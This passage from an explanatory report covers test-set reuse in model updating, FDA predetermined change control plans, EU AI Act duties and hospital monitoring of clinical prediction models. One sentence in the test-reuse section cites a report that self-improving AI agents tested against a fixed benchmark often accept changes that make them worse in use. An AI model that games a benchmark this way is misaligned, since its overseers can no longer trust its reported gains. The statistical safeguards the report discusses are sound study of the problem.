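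Tests become less reliable if a developer keeps reusing the same cases. Suppose 50 challengers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer tests each on the same 100 cases. Each score has a standard error of four points, so if the models' errors are independent, the best score will average about 89%, nine points above the true accuracy, by chance alone. With 10,000 test cases, the best score would average only about 81%.

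The problem gets worse when a developer uses each result to design the next model. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 changes on one set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change was harmful. Testing each change at the 10% level without correction approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, AUROC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

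Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether each change passed. This leaves a finite number of possible pass/fail histories, so a statistical correction can cover them all. But 15 tests create 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible comparisons, and a simple Bonferroni correction of a 10% error limit would require each result to be significant at about the 0.0003% level. They therefore designed methods that reassign the error allowance from approved changes to later tests and account for the similarity between successive models. The most effective method also uses an update plan that the developer describes in advance.

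In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly useful updates, the Bonferroni correction approved an average of two updates in 15 tests, while the best new method approved 5.5. The final models had AUROCs of 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction and 0.80 with the best new method. The new methods also did better on intensive-care data, but by smaller margins.

The practical damage from reusing test sets is less clear. Image classifiers scored 3% to 15% lower on a new test set for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% lower on one for ImageNet, even though researchers had tried to match the original collections. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of these drops to distribution shift, citing the researchers who built the new sets. Automated developers may pose a greater risk because they can run far more tests. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports that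 AI agents improving themselves against a fixed benchmark often accept changes that make them worse in use. It proposes releasing only pass-or-fail decisions and spreading an error allowance over every possible history.

Drift gives an operator another reason to replace test cases, because a test set becomes outdated even if nobody has over-fitted a model to it. A hospital could label a new random sample of cases each month, use it for one round of testing and then add it to the training data.

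### What regulators require

Statistical research on updating medical AI grew partly out of a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had traditionally approved locked models, which do not change with use, and required a new review for significant changes. It proposed to approve in advance a manufacturer's procedure for future updates. Congress gave such procedures a legal basis in December 2022, under the name "predetermined change control plan".

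The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which dates from August 2025. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, summarizes its requirements. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. It also specifies whether they will be automatic and whether every device will receive the same update or each site will have its own.
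- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the standards that an update has to meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

A plan for a sepsis model might allow quarterly retraining on the same inputs if sensitivity stays above a set level in every age group. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer with an authorized plan does not need a new application for each change the plan covers. Other changes may still need one. For example, using the sepsis model to predict strokes would fall outside the plan because it would change the model's purpose.

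Research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues on AI devices from 2023 to 2025 found that most manufacturers did not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

The EU's AI Act has similar provisions for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. If a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires its developer to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment. Under Article 72, the developer must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, to monitor it and to suspend its use if they have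 reason to think it presents a risk.

The Act's original timetable applied most of these duties from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the duties for AI in medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026.

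### Who monitors models in a hospital

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) write in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals have long relied on users' complaints to find failing models. By the time doctors notice a problem, patients may have been at risk and doctors may have lost trust in the model. The paper proposes four kinds of work and suggests who should lead each.

| Work | Who leads it | Main limitation |
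|---|---|---|
| Design models that depend on stable patterns, or that keep learning | Data scientists, with clinicians | Cannot prevent all drift |
| Watch for planned changes to software, tests and guidelines | Clinicians, informatics specialists and IT staff | Takes much expert time and misses unplanned changes |
| Monitor data and performance, and update models when needed | Data scientists, with clinicians | May react to changes that do not matter clinically |
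| Investigate users' complaints | Clinicians, informatics specialists and IT staff | Finds problems only after users notice them |

Watching for planned changes could have caught Toronto's switch to a new troponin test before any unscaled values reached CHARTwatch. A statistical monitor could have detected the switch only after the unusual values arrived. Someone in the laboratory knew the change was coming, and the hospital needed a way to tell the people who ran the model, as well as a list of the models that used troponin.

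Feng and colleagues propose assigning the work to a permanent unit based on hospitals' existing quality-improvement teams. Clinicians and administrators would judge how a change in care might affect a model, statisticians would choose the monitoring methods, and IT staff and the model's developers would help find and fix faults. The unit would report current performance to users and could revise a model or suspend its use.

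Both proposals describe how monitoring should work but do not test whether it improves care. They may also be hard for small hospitals to follow. Davis and colleagues call for practical advice that takes local resources into account, so that patients benefit at community hospitals and not only at large academic centres. For organizations that cannot yet store model versions or divide cases between two models, Sadeghian and colleagues recommend automating updates only after setting up version storage, which a hospital needs in order to roll back an update.
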